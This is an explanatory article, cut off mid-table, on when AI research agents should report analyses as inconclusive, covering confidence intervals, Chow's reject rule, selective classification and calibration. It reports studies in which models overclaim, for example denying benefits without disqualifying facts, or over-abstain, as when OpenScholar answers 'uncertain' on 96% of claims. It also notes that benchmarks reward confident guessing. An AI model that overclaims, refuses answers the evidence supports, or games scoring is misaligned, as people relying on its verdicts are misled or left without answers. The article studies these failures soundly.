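# When an AI System Should Report an Analysis as Inconclusive

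## What an inconclusive finding is

An inconclusive finding is a report that the evidence, as analysed, does not settle a question. Fields that have to act on incomplete evidence often have a formal version of it. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that makes recommendations on preventive care, issues an "I statement" when the evidence on a service is too scarce, poor or conflicting for the panel to weigh benefits against harms. The panel then recommends neither for nor against the service, according to USPSTF's *Identifying Evidence Gaps*.

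AI systems now face the same choice because they carry out analyses themselves. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports analyses or experiments with little human intervention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how such a system breaks its goal into smaller tasks, searches the literature, writes and runs code, inspects intermediate results, looks for errors and changes its plan. Eventually it stops and commits to a verdict, its final statement about the hypothesis.

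An analysis can have four outcomes. The evidence may support the claim. It may instead support a null finding, which concludes that an effect is absent or too small to matter and needs its own evidence. A weak conclusion gives an answer but marks its support as limited, with a probability or a qualifying phrase. An inconclusive finding leaves the question open. People often confuse null and inconclusive findings.

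### Four results from a tutoring trial

Suppose a school district wants to know whether a tutoring programme raises test scores by at least 5 points. The district chose this threshold, called the smallest effect of interest, before seeing any data because a smaller gain would not justify the programme's cost. Researchers randomly assign pupils to tutoring or ordinary lessons, test everyone at the end of the year and subtract one group's average score from the other's. The difference is an estimate of the true effect, because a different set of pupils would have produced a different number.

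A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate. The 95% describes the method rather than any single range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers calculate such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average will contain the true effect. If the assumptions behind the analysis hold, the interval can be read as the effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Here are four ways the trial could come out, with p-values calculated from the intervals using the usual normal approximation.

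| 95% interval (points) | Best estimate | p-value for "no effect" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 9 | below 0.0001 | Supported: the gain is at least 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 1 | Null finding: any effect is too small to matter |
| 1 to 7 | 4 | 0.009 | Weak conclusion: some gain, perhaps too small to matter |
| −3 to 13 | 5 | 0.22 | Inconclusive: anything from a slight loss to a large gain |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if tutoring had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. For the interval from −3 to 13, it is 0.22, so if tutoring had no effect, about 22 trials in 100 would still show a gap of 5 points or more. This does not mean there is a 22% chance that tutoring has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which happens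 when the 95% interval excludes zero.

By that convention −2 to 2 and −3 to 13 are both "not significant", and plenty of papers would report both as "no effect". This is about right for −2 to 2, since the trial has ruled out any gain near 5 points, but badly wrong for −3 to 13. The best estimate from that result is 5 points, more than the 4 points behind the significant result of 1 to 7. Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can only be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. A null finding needs an upper limit on the effect, which equivalence tests supply.

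Significance does no better at identifying supported claims. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes an imaginary district that is considering a reading app and has set 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) as the smallest gain worth paying for. In a trial with 100 pupils in each group, app users score 0.30 higher, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.58. In a trial with 10,000 in each group, they score 0.03 higher, with an interval from roughly 0.002 to 0.058. The p-value is 0.034 in both trials. The small trial shows a gain but not whether it reaches 0.2. The large trial's result is also significant, but it is a null finding because the whole interval is below 0.2.

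That small trial's result resembles the tutoring interval of 1 to 7, and sources differ on what to call it. Patra and Jha describe its data as inconclusive about whether the app matters. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, sorts clinical trials by where the interval lies and has a separate class, imprecise positive, for effects that are significant but of uncertain size. The second label is more informative. An interval from 1 to 7 does not settle whether the gain reaches 5 points, but it supports the weaker claim that tutoring helps somewhat, which the label "inconclusive" alone would leave out.

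A result can also be conclusive in one direction and inconclusive in the other. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) gives a finance example in which the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.034 and changes of 0.02 or more matter. The data rule out a harm of that size but not a benefit, so "no effect" is half right. The inconclusive tutoring result is similar. Its interval of −3 to 13 rules out a loss of 5 points, and a careful report would include that.

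Even trained people seem to misread statistical results very often. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods. Showing participants intervals instead of p-values helped a little. Published research has the same problem. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined 15 effects that a large project repeating cancer-biology experiments had treated as null, and found that 11 were inconclusive. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that only 4% to 8% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant result explicitly consider that a real effect may have gone undetected.

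### Why evidence fails to settle a question

The simplest cause of an inconclusive finding is too little data. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 large randomised trials of school programmes in Britain and the United States, with over 1.2 million pupils. The mean effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the mean width of the confidence interval was 0.30. An interval that wide around that effect runs from −0.09 to 0.21, so it includes both no gain and the 0.2 that the district with the reading app hoped for. *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* (Nevill), an account from the British funder of 82 of the trials, reports that 40% of the estimates counted as uninformative, meaning small and imprecise. These studies were expensive and well run, so an agent working with whatever dataset it can download should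 not expect more precise estimates.

A finding can also be inconclusive when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. Suppose a tutoring trial in one district estimates an effect of 6 to 12 points, and a trial in another estimates −2 to 2. Both estimates are precise, and their midpoints differ by 9 points, far more than chance would normally produce. An average of the two might describe neither district. Each district has its own answer, but whether tutoring works in general remains an open question until someone finds out what differed between the two.

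A design that cannot test the claim is harder to spot because the output may look excellent. Suppose the interval of 6 to 12 came from comparing schools that volunteered for tutoring with schools that did not. Patra and Jha raise this case for their reading app, where volunteering schools may have more enthusiastic teachers, and no statistical guarantee can rule that out. Adding pupils would only narrow the interval around the wrong quantity. According to the USPSTF, a flawed study design can by itself make a body of evidence "inadequate", as can inconsistent results, imprecision or poor applicability to the people in question.

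A result can also be inconclusive because it changes with the method. Suppose the interval is 6 to 12 when the analyst drops pupils who skipped sessions, and −2 to 4 when those pupils stay in. That one decision changes the verdict from supported to null. Unless there is a good reason to prefer one analysis, the trial does not settle the question. Patra and Jha cite several projects in which independent teams analysed the same data to answer the same question and reached substantially different conclusions.

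Finally, the run may have failed. A script may crash, only half of a file may load, or a search may run out of budget. None of this is evidence about tutoring, but an agent can easily report it as if it were. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), Ai, Wu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 molecular biology claims, using five retrieved abstracts for each. Its verdicts matched those of expert-curated databases only 52% of the time, and it called too many claims refuted because it treated a failure to find support as refutation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes one safeguard, in a system that checks whether AI agents have met set criteria. When the search budget runs out, the system records the criterion as unmet by default, but adds an evidence-missing marker so that nobody mistakes the entry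 for a violation backed by evidence.

An agent that reports "inconclusive" should name the cause, because different causes need different remedies. A reader who is told only that the tutoring trial was inconclusive cannot tell whether to recruit another thousand pupils or rerun the script.

### Insufficient evidence versus declining to answer

"The evidence is insufficient" is a claim that can be right or wrong. It is right for the interval from −3 to 13, but for an interval of 6 to 12 from a sound trial it is false, as "tutoring has no effect" would be. Declining to answer, or abstention, makes no claim about the evidence, so it can be unhelpful but can't misstate the evidence. A system might abstain because its confidence is low or because the question falls outside its remit.

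Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, build this separation into a system for checking scientific claims. The system splits a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, compares each with sentences from the evidence, and labels the whole claim supported, refuted or "not enough information". A separate step then withholds the label if a confidence score is too low. This step can withhold any of the three labels, so the system may not even report whether the evidence is sufficient.

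Reporting low confidence is a poor substitute for describing the evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) covers AI agents that decide whether a market on some event should settle as yes or no. Each agent must choose one and can attach a low confidence, but it cannot report that the evidence does not resolve the question. Some agents correctly noted that they had only forecasts of the event and no record of what happened, but they still had to answer yes or no. Someone who sees "yes, 50%" cannot know whether there was strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all.

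Whether "uncertain" can count as a correct answer depends on how a test's designers built the answer key. Every claim in Ai and colleagues' benchmark has a true label of support or refute, so they score "uncertain" as an abstention. That is reasonable for claims that the literature as a whole has settled. But five abstracts may well not be enough to settle a claim that five hundred papers do settle, and a system given only those five would be correct to call them insufficient. Readers can interpret that verdict only if the system also reports what it examined.

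### Two opposite failures

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence supports. Describing an interval of −3 to 13 as either "no effect" or "a 5-point gain" is overclaiming. The opposite failure is using "inconclusive" to avoid an answer the data support, for instance by responding to an interval of 6 to 12 with a paragraph about the need for further research.

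A model that is corrected for deciding without enough facts can start to withhold decisions it has the facts to make. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado. In 56% of them, they left out facts needed for a decision, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Given a plain request, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 recognised 30% of the incomplete cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 8%. Sonnet denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although nothing in them disqualified the claimant. The team then added detailed instructions, including one to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing. GPT 5.2 rose to 90% on the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on the complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. A test with only incomplete cases would have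 missed that fall, and a program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 100% on it.

Some systems come fairly close to that program. Ai and colleagues found that OpenScholar, a literature-search system, answered "uncertain" on 96% of 102 claims about planets outside the solar system. FIRE, a claim checker running on the same underlying model, answered "uncertain" on 7% and matched the expert label on 70%, so the papers needed to settle most of the claims were evidently available. OpenScholar may have accurately reported that its search found little, in which case the search was at fault, but the person asking still gets no answer.

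Which failure is worse depends on who is harmed. In the unemployment cases, a wrongful denial takes income from someone out of work, and a wrongful approval creates a debt that the state may later try to collect. A needless "inconclusive" makes the claimant wait while the file goes back for more fact-finding, which Afane and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck in the system.

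## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A wrongful denial of benefits, a wrongful approval and a needless delay do different amounts of harm. Once someone puts numbers on those harms, simple arithmetic gives the probability at which an agent should answer instead of reporting "inconclusive". The arithmetic dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed text.

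### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published the rule in 1957, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machine examined a smudged character and either named it or rejected it, giving no answer. Every combination of true character and decision had its own cost. Reading a 4 as an asterisk, for instance, might do less harm than reading it as a 9. Chow required only that a misreading cost more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct reading. The machine calculated the expected cost of each decision by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then chose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

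If all misreadings cost the same, the rule shrinks to a single threshold. The machine names the most probable character when its probability is above

(cost of an error − cost of rejecting) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

and rejects otherwise. With costs of 10 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, the threshold is 0.9.

The 1957 paper also describes a character-reading machine that never makes a mistake. It identifies a character only when the signal could not have come from any other character, and it rejects everything else. Such a machine can exist only if smudging has limits, and it may reject many characters.

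In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that a recognition system's error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates alone. Suppose a machine rejects every character whose chance of error exceeds 10%, and its owner raises the limit to 11%. The characters it newly accepts each have a chance of error between 10% and 11%. If they make up 2% of all characters, they add about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these increases from a limit of zero to the current limit gives the total error rate, without anyone having to identify misread characters. This is useful for an agent working on questions without an answer key, but it holds only if the machine's probabilities are accurate.

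### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its current name, selective classification, and described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. A selective classifier has two parts. One part, h, picks an answer h(x) for each case x. The other, g, decides whether to release it, with g(x) = 1 for an answer and g(x) = 0 for an abstention. If y is the true answer and ℓ is the loss from a wrong one, then

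coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(h(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E stands for the average over all cases. Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose an agent judges 100 scientific claims and sorts them by its confidence.

| Confidence | Claims | Wrong | Coverage if it answers down to here | Selective risk |
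|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 70% | 11% |
| Low | 30 | 12 | 100% | 20% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. Here the curve rises from left to right because the agent makes most of its errors where its confidence is low. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat at 20%, and abstaining would lose answers without lowering the error rate among the rest. If the agent were most confident where it was most often wrong, abstaining would raise that error rate. The area under the curve is a common summary. It equals the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

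The left end of an estimated curve may be unreliable because it rests on few answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues apply a standard inequality to this problem. When the selective risk is estimated from 200 answers, the chance that the estimate is off by more than 10 percentage points is at most 4%. With 40 answers, that upper bound rises to 90%, which is too high to be useful.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the noise-free case, where some rule the classifier could learn gets every case right. Most data analysis is far from meeting this condition. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to ordinary neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets an acceptable error rate, and their method makes an already trained network abstain often enough to stay within it with high probability.

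### Three ways to pose the problem

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three versions of the problem. The table above has enough information to work through all three.

The first version, Chow's, sets a fixed penalty for abstaining. If that penalty is 0.3 times the penalty for an error, the agent should answer whenever its chance of error is below 0.3. It therefore answers for the high and medium groups, whose error rates are 5% and 20%, and withholds answers for the low group, whose error rate is 40%.

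In the second version, the agent answers as many claims as it can while keeping the selective risk within a cap. With a cap of 10%, it can answer all 40 claims in the high group, where it expects 2 errors, and 20 of the 30 in the medium group, where it expects 4. That makes 6 expected errors in 60 answers. The agent has no reason to prefer one medium claim to another, so it picks the 20 at random.

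The third version minimizes errors while meeting a minimum coverage. If the agent must answer at least 55 claims, it answers the whole high group and 15 claims chosen at random from the medium group, with 5 expected errors, or 9%.

Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form in every version. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, then gives it if that loss is below a cut-off and abstains if it is above. The versions differ only in how the cut-off is found. If the loss equals the cut-off, the classifier chooses at random whether to answer, but such ties almost never happen where confidence varies continuously.

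A cap on the average error rate usually allows a looser cut-off for individual claims. In the example, the cap is 10%, but the agent answers claims with a 20% chance of error because the safer claims bring the average down. A reader who takes "at most 10% errors" to apply to each answer will therefore underestimate the risk of some answers.

For an agent that reports on a single question, a fixed cost makes more sense than a cap or a quota, which make the verdict on one claim depend on which other claims arrived in the same batch. That dependence is fine for screening thousands of abstracts when two reviewers can check those left undecided. But a school district that asks about one tutoring programme should get the same verdict whatever else the agent did that week.

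The usual objection to a fixed cost, which Franc and colleagues also raise, is that people often can't state one, particularly when errors and abstentions come in different units, such as wrong diagnoses and hours of a specialist's time. The objection is fair, but a cap also sets a cost, and the user doesn't see it. The agent in the example answers claims with up to a 20% chance of error, so it behaves exactly as if an abstention cost a fifth of an error.

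### When the errors have different costs

Wrongly supporting a claim and wrongly refuting it seldom do equal harm. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given all the evidence. This is a different quantity from the p-value, which assumes that there is no effect. Suppose that false support costs 10, false refutation costs 4, an inconclusive finding costs 1 and a correct verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

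- support: 10 × (1 − p)
- refute: 4 × p
- report inconclusive: 1

Reporting support has an expected cost no more than that of reporting "inconclusive" when 10(1 − p) ≤ 1, or p is at least 0.9. The same is true of reporting refutation when 4p ≤ 1, or p is at most 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.9, the agent should report the question as inconclusive. In general, if false support costs S, false refutation costs R and an inconclusive finding costs C, the threshold for support is 1 − C/S and the threshold for refutation is C/R. These thresholds depend only on the ratios of the costs, so they are the same whether the district counts in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

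The inconclusive zone is asymmetric because wrongly endorsing the claim is a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it. The system therefore needs strong evidence to endorse the claim and less to reject it.

As the cost of an inconclusive finding (C) rises, the middle zone narrows from both sides, and it disappears when C reaches S × R / (S + R). With the costs above, that is 40/14, or about 2.86. At that point both thresholds are 0.71, and if C is any higher, the agent should always pick a side. C can easily be that high, for instance when a clinic has to treat or discharge a patient tonight. Without a middle zone, the agent supports the claim when the odds in its favour exceed S/R, here 2.5 to 1. Abdaljalil and colleagues derive the same odds rule for their claim checker.

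They also assume that abstaining carries no penalty, and the method fails if that assumption is taken literally. When C is zero, the thresholds move to 1 and 0, and the best policy is to abstain unless completely certain. An agent whose designers set no penalty for "inconclusive" therefore has no incentive to report anything else.

In the tutoring trial, for example, the claim is that tutoring raises scores by at least 5 points. The intervals for the trial's four results give this claim the probabilities below, assuming that every effect size was equally plausible before the trial and that the usual normal approximation holds.

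| 95% interval (points) | Probability that the gain is at least 5 | Cheapest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | 0.996 | Support |
| −2 to 2 | below 0.001 | Refute |
| 1 to 7 | 0.26 | Inconclusive, only just |
| −3 to 13 | 0.50 | Inconclusive |

The probability in the third row is just above the refutation threshold, and the assumption behind it is generous to tutoring, since large trials of school programmes have mostly found small effects. An analyst who accounted for those trials would get a lower probability, probably low enough to refute the claim. The weaker claim that tutoring helps at all has a probability of 0.996 in that row, so the agent should support it.

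Nobody knows the costs exactly, but the thresholds are not very sensitive to them. If false support costs 20 instead of 10, the support threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and if it costs 5, the threshold falls to 0.8. Neither change affects the verdict on the interval from −3 to 13. An agent can run the calculation over a range of plausible costs and debate the costs only if the verdict changes within that range.

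### A weak conclusion as a fourth option

Besides giving a flat answer or none, the agent could say "tutoring probably works". Suppose this weaker conclusion costs 3 if it is wrong, because readers who were told "probably" will have taken precautions, and 0.5 if it is right, because some of them will have held back from a good programme. If p is the probability that the conclusion is right, its expected cost is 3(1 − p) + 0.5p, or 3 − 2.5p.

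The expected cost of a weak conclusion, 3 − 2.5p, is lower than the cost of an inconclusive finding when p is above 0.8. It is also lower than the cost of full support, 10(1 − p), until p reaches about 0.933. The weak conclusion is therefore best when p is between 0.8 and about 0.93, a range that covers the top of the previous inconclusive zone and the bottom of the previous support zone.

| Probability that the claim is true | Support | Weak conclusion | Inconclusive | Refute |
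|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.50 | 2.63 | 1 | **0.60** |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.75 | **1** | 2.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.50 | **0.88** | 1 | 3.40 |
| 0.92 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 1 | 3.68 |
| 0.97 | **0.30** | 0.58 | 1 | 3.88 |

The gains from the weak conclusion are small. At 0.85, it saves 0.12 compared with "inconclusive", while a flat statement of support would add 0.5. So an agent that isn't sure its readers will notice the word "probably" risks more than it could gain.

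Suppose a share k of readers treat "probably works" as "works". The cost of the weak conclusion is then k times the cost of full support plus (1 − k) times the weak conclusion's original cost. The upper limit of its zone stays at 0.933, but the lower limit becomes (2 + 7k) / (2.5 + 7.5k). This lower limit rises from 0.8 to 0.86 if a quarter of readers ignore the qualifier, and to 0.88 if half do. If all of them do, the weak conclusion has the same cost as full support, and the threshold returns to 0.9.

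### Why not just report the probability?

There is a good argument that the agent shouldn't choose verdicts at all, because the costs of error fall on readers and differ between them. Suppose the agent finds p = 0.85 for the tutoring claim, has no weak conclusion available and reports "inconclusive". A second district has volunteers who would do the tutoring for free, so false support costs it only 2. Its threshold for support is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, and it should go ahead. But from "inconclusive" alone, the district can learn only that p is between 0.25 and 0.9. That range includes its threshold, so it can't tell whether to go ahead without the value of p, which the agent had but didn't report.

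This argument is right if the probability is calibrated, meaning that claims put at 85% turn out true 85% of the time, and if readers use it as intended. Every reader can then apply their own costs of error, and a verdict adds only convenience.

The part of that condition about readers is less likely to hold. Even statisticians often misread intervals and p-values, as the previous section described, and readers would probably not interpret a bare "0.85" much better. This is a reason to give a verdict along with the number, but not to withhold the number, because a reader who ignores it is no worse off than one who never saw it. The exception is a reader who rounds 0.85 up to "true" and acts on it, since acting at that probability has an expected cost of 1.5, against 1 for waiting.

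Poor calibration does more damage. Suppose only 80% of the claims to which an agent assigns a 95% probability are true. The agent will support them all, expecting a cost of 0.5 per claim, but the real cost will average 2, twice the cost of reporting "inconclusive". Readers who apply their own thresholds to the agent's probability will make the same mistake. Reporting only the verdict wouldn't protect them, because the agent based it on the same faulty number. If anything, publishing the probability helps, because other people can check it against what turns out to be true.

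Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities because it compares the probability itself with a cost. Capping the error rate with a cut-off tuned on labelled cases requires only a score that ranks the cases correctly. An agent that says 95% whenever it should say 80%, and 80% whenever it should say 60%, still ranks its answers correctly, and anyone with enough labelled cases can correct its probabilities.

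### Where a language model's confidence comes from

All of this assumes p is known. A statistical analysis can sometimes supply it, as with the tutoring intervals. When a language model makes the judgement by reading papers or interpreting its own results, p has to come from another source, and three are common.

The first is token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model must answer "supported" or "refuted", its probability for "supported" can serve as p. This takes little compute, but it measures how likely the model is to use that word, and the model may split its probability among "supported", "confirmed" and "yes". The probability also depends on any reasoning the model writes before answering. After three paragraphs that argue for "supported", that word is nearly certain to come next, even if the first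 paragraph contains a mistake.

Agreement across samples avoids some of this. The user runs the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording, and counts the answers. If 17 runs out of 20 come out as "supported", the estimate is 0.85. With only twenty runs, the standard error is 0.08, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1. Depending on where it falls in that range, the verdict with the lowest expected loss could be "inconclusive", a weak conclusion or full support. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take nearly 1,300 runs, which is infeasible for an agent that spends hours on each analysis. Asking the agent to predict its own agreement rate would not solve the problem, because agents estimate their own stability poorly. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that misunderstands a statistical test may misunderstand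 it in all twenty runs.

The third source is stated confidence, where the model writes "I am 85% confident". This works with any model and requires nothing extra. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and only training can tie it to how often the model is right. Training can also weaken that tie, because tests that give no credit for abstaining reward confident guesses.

A less common method uses the model's internal state. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside a language model after each token whether the final answer would be correct. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores a fixed amount in between. The model stops writing as soon as the probe's estimate of the chance of a correct answer falls below that amount, which applies Chow's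 threshold after each token instead of once at the end.

They tested it on Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, two small models now several generations old. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods. Qwen2.5 improved from 43% to 91%, while the best alternative reached 75%. The ranking was clearly useful, but Phi-3 was still wrong on more than a third of the few problems it answered.

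Stopping early can also be a mistake, because a line of reasoning that looks bad halfway through may recover. Davidov and colleagues' proofs that their rule beats a single check at a fixed point cover only cases where such recoveries don't happen or where the rule never stops before that point. The proofs also assume a perfect estimate of the chance of success. A bigger obstacle for research agents is that the probe learns from problems with known answers, such as the thousands available from mathematics competitions. Open research questions can't be used to train it because their answers aren't known.

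### A test on scientific claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested selective classification on scientific material and reported that abstention substantially reduces error at moderate coverage. Their results support this much less strongly than the summary suggests.

The experiments used two benchmarks. SciFact contains scientific claims with evidence sentences chosen by annotators, and the possible labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". PubMedQA contains biomedical questions, each with an abstract, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. The experiments tested six language models, ranging from the old, small Flan-T5-large to GPT-5.2. In the full system, these models only split the claims into conditions, typically two to four. A separate model, the same in every test, scored how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. The system refuted a claim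 if the evidence contradicted any critical condition, and supported it only if there was evidence for every critical condition. For PubMedQA, one supported condition could be enough for a "yes" if nothing contradicted the others.

The system's confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition. The paper acknowledges that this score can be equally low when evidence is missing and when there is strong evidence on both sides.

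On PubMedQA, abstaining made things worse. The table shows the error rate among the answers given.

| Model | All questions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

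For all six models, the error rate was higher at 80% and at 90% coverage than with no abstention, because the answers the system withheld were less often wrong than the ones it gave. With Flan-T5 at 80% coverage, about 35% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, against 46% of those given. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that raising the confidence threshold cannot raise the selective risk if less confident answers are at least as error-prone as more confident ones. The table shows that this condition did not hold. The area under the curve is lower than the overall error rate for every model (0.389 for Flan-T5, for example), so abstention presumably does help once the system withholds far more than a fifth of its answers.

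Breaking each question into conditions seems to have caused much of the inaccuracy. When the researchers skipped that step and checked each question as a whole, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 35% to 55%, and Mistral's from 37.5% to 55%. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would answer if asked directly.

There is reason to doubt what the SciFact test measured, although its results look better. The error rate was about 60% for every model with no abstention and about 50% at 80% coverage. But in one of the control experiments, with the evidence check switched off, the system fell back on a noncommittal label for every claim and scored 100% accuracy. Its macro-F1, which averages performance across the three labels, was 0.333, as a perfect score on one label and zero on the other two would give. So the correct label for every claim in the test must have been "not enough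 information", although SciFact also contains supported and refuted claims. The main results fit this too. If only one label occurs, an accuracy of 39.5% implies a macro-F1 of 0.189, the published figure.

On that reading, the SciFact experiment measures little besides overclaiming. The system was given claims that the evidence did not settle, and it returned a definite verdict on roughly 60% of them. Even after it dropped the fifth of its answers it was least confident in, about half of the rest were wrong. The experiment can't show whether the system would have recognised a claim that the evidence did settle.

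### Turning a confidence score into a guarantee

A team would have spotted the PubMedQA problem if it had drawn the risk-coverage curve on labelled cases before choosing a threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turns that precaution into a formal procedure that works with any model and any confidence score, however bad.

The user chooses two numbers: the highest acceptable error rate among the answers the system gives, say 10%, and the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds that limit anyway, also 10% here. The user also needs a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. For each candidate threshold, the procedure tests whether the calibration set gives enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate is above 10%.

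Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the model answers 200 calibration cases and gets 10 wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 10 or fewer errors would be 0.008. This is strong evidence that the true rate is below 10%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, the observed rate would be 7.5%, still below the 10% limit, but the chance of 15 or fewer errors would be 0.14, so the threshold would fail. A user who checked only that the observed error rate was under 10% would have accepted it.

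When many thresholds are tested, one of them may pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 10% by the number of thresholds. The p-value of 0.008 still passes with ten thresholds, where the cutoff is 0.01, but not with a thousand, where it is 0.0001. A less conservative method is to fix an order in advance, typically from the strictest threshold to the loosest, test each one at the full 10%, and stop at the first failure. Every threshold that passed before that point is safe to use. If none passes, the user learns that the confidence score is unsuitable for this purpose. The PubMedQA system would have failed a 10% limit at the coverage levels in the table.

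Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error limit of 15%. They used 5,000 pictures for calibration and 45,000 to check the result, and ignored any threshold at which the classifier labelled fewer than 25 calibration pictures.

The guarantee covers the average over all answers. Suppose that 90% of an agent's answers concern familiar kinds of claim, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% concern an unusual kind, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 5.8%, well within the limit, but someone who asks only about the unusual kind still faces the 40% rate. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a similar effect, in which abstention improved a classifier's overall accuracy but left some demographic groups worse off.

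### Unfamiliar questions

The proof behind Learn then Test assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as the cases that follow. If an agent calibrates its threshold on molecular biology and then answers a question about exoplanets, the guarantee does not apply. Above a confidence of 0.9, the model may be right 95% of the time in the first field and 60% of the time in the second, even though the threshold is the same and the answers sound equally confident.

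A research agent has to be calibrated on questions with known answers, but its job is to work on unanswered ones. Settled questions are likely to be easier, with more literature and clearer results, so the error rate measured on them will probably be lower than the agent's error rate in actual use.

Part of the remedy is to check for unfamiliarity separately. Lenders and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a system abstains because a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the case is unlike its training data. A model can be very confident about an unfamiliar case, so checking for ambiguity does not replace checking for novelty. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a novelty check to an image classifier and allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures. It flagged more than 99% of pictures from a different collection. When a picture was merely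 ambiguous, the classifier gave a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. Recognizing that a research question is new in a way that matters is surely harder than telling two sets of photographs apart.

When no suitable calibration set exists, the agent can at least state a range for p. Suppose that its confidence of 0.95 might mean anything from 0.7 to 0.95 in the new field. "Inconclusive" has the lowest expected cost at the bottom of that range, and full support has the lowest at the top. Each verdict's expected cost is linear in p, so the choice depends only on the average of p over the range. If all values are equally plausible, the average is 0.825, and a weak conclusion has the lowest expected cost.

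## Checking whether the data can settle the question

The consequences of error determine how strong the evidence must be before an agent gives an answer. Before running an analysis, an analyst can mostly work out whether the dataset can supply evidence that strong. The procedure is to fix the smallest effect of interest, write a decision rule, check the power or expected precision, run the analysis, and then apply the rule to the resulting interval.

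### The decision rule

The district with the tutoring programme chose its smallest effect of interest, 5 points, before the trial. Someone who has already seen an estimate of 4 can make the programme look worthwhile by choosing 3, or pointless by choosing 6. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects language models used as judges, treats changes below 0.02 in its score as unimportant. It discloses that this threshold was chosen after the first model's results, so readers know to give the threshold less weight.

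A decision rule assigns a verdict to every interval that could occur. For the tutoring trial it might look like this:

| 95% interval for the gain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely at or above 5 | Supported |
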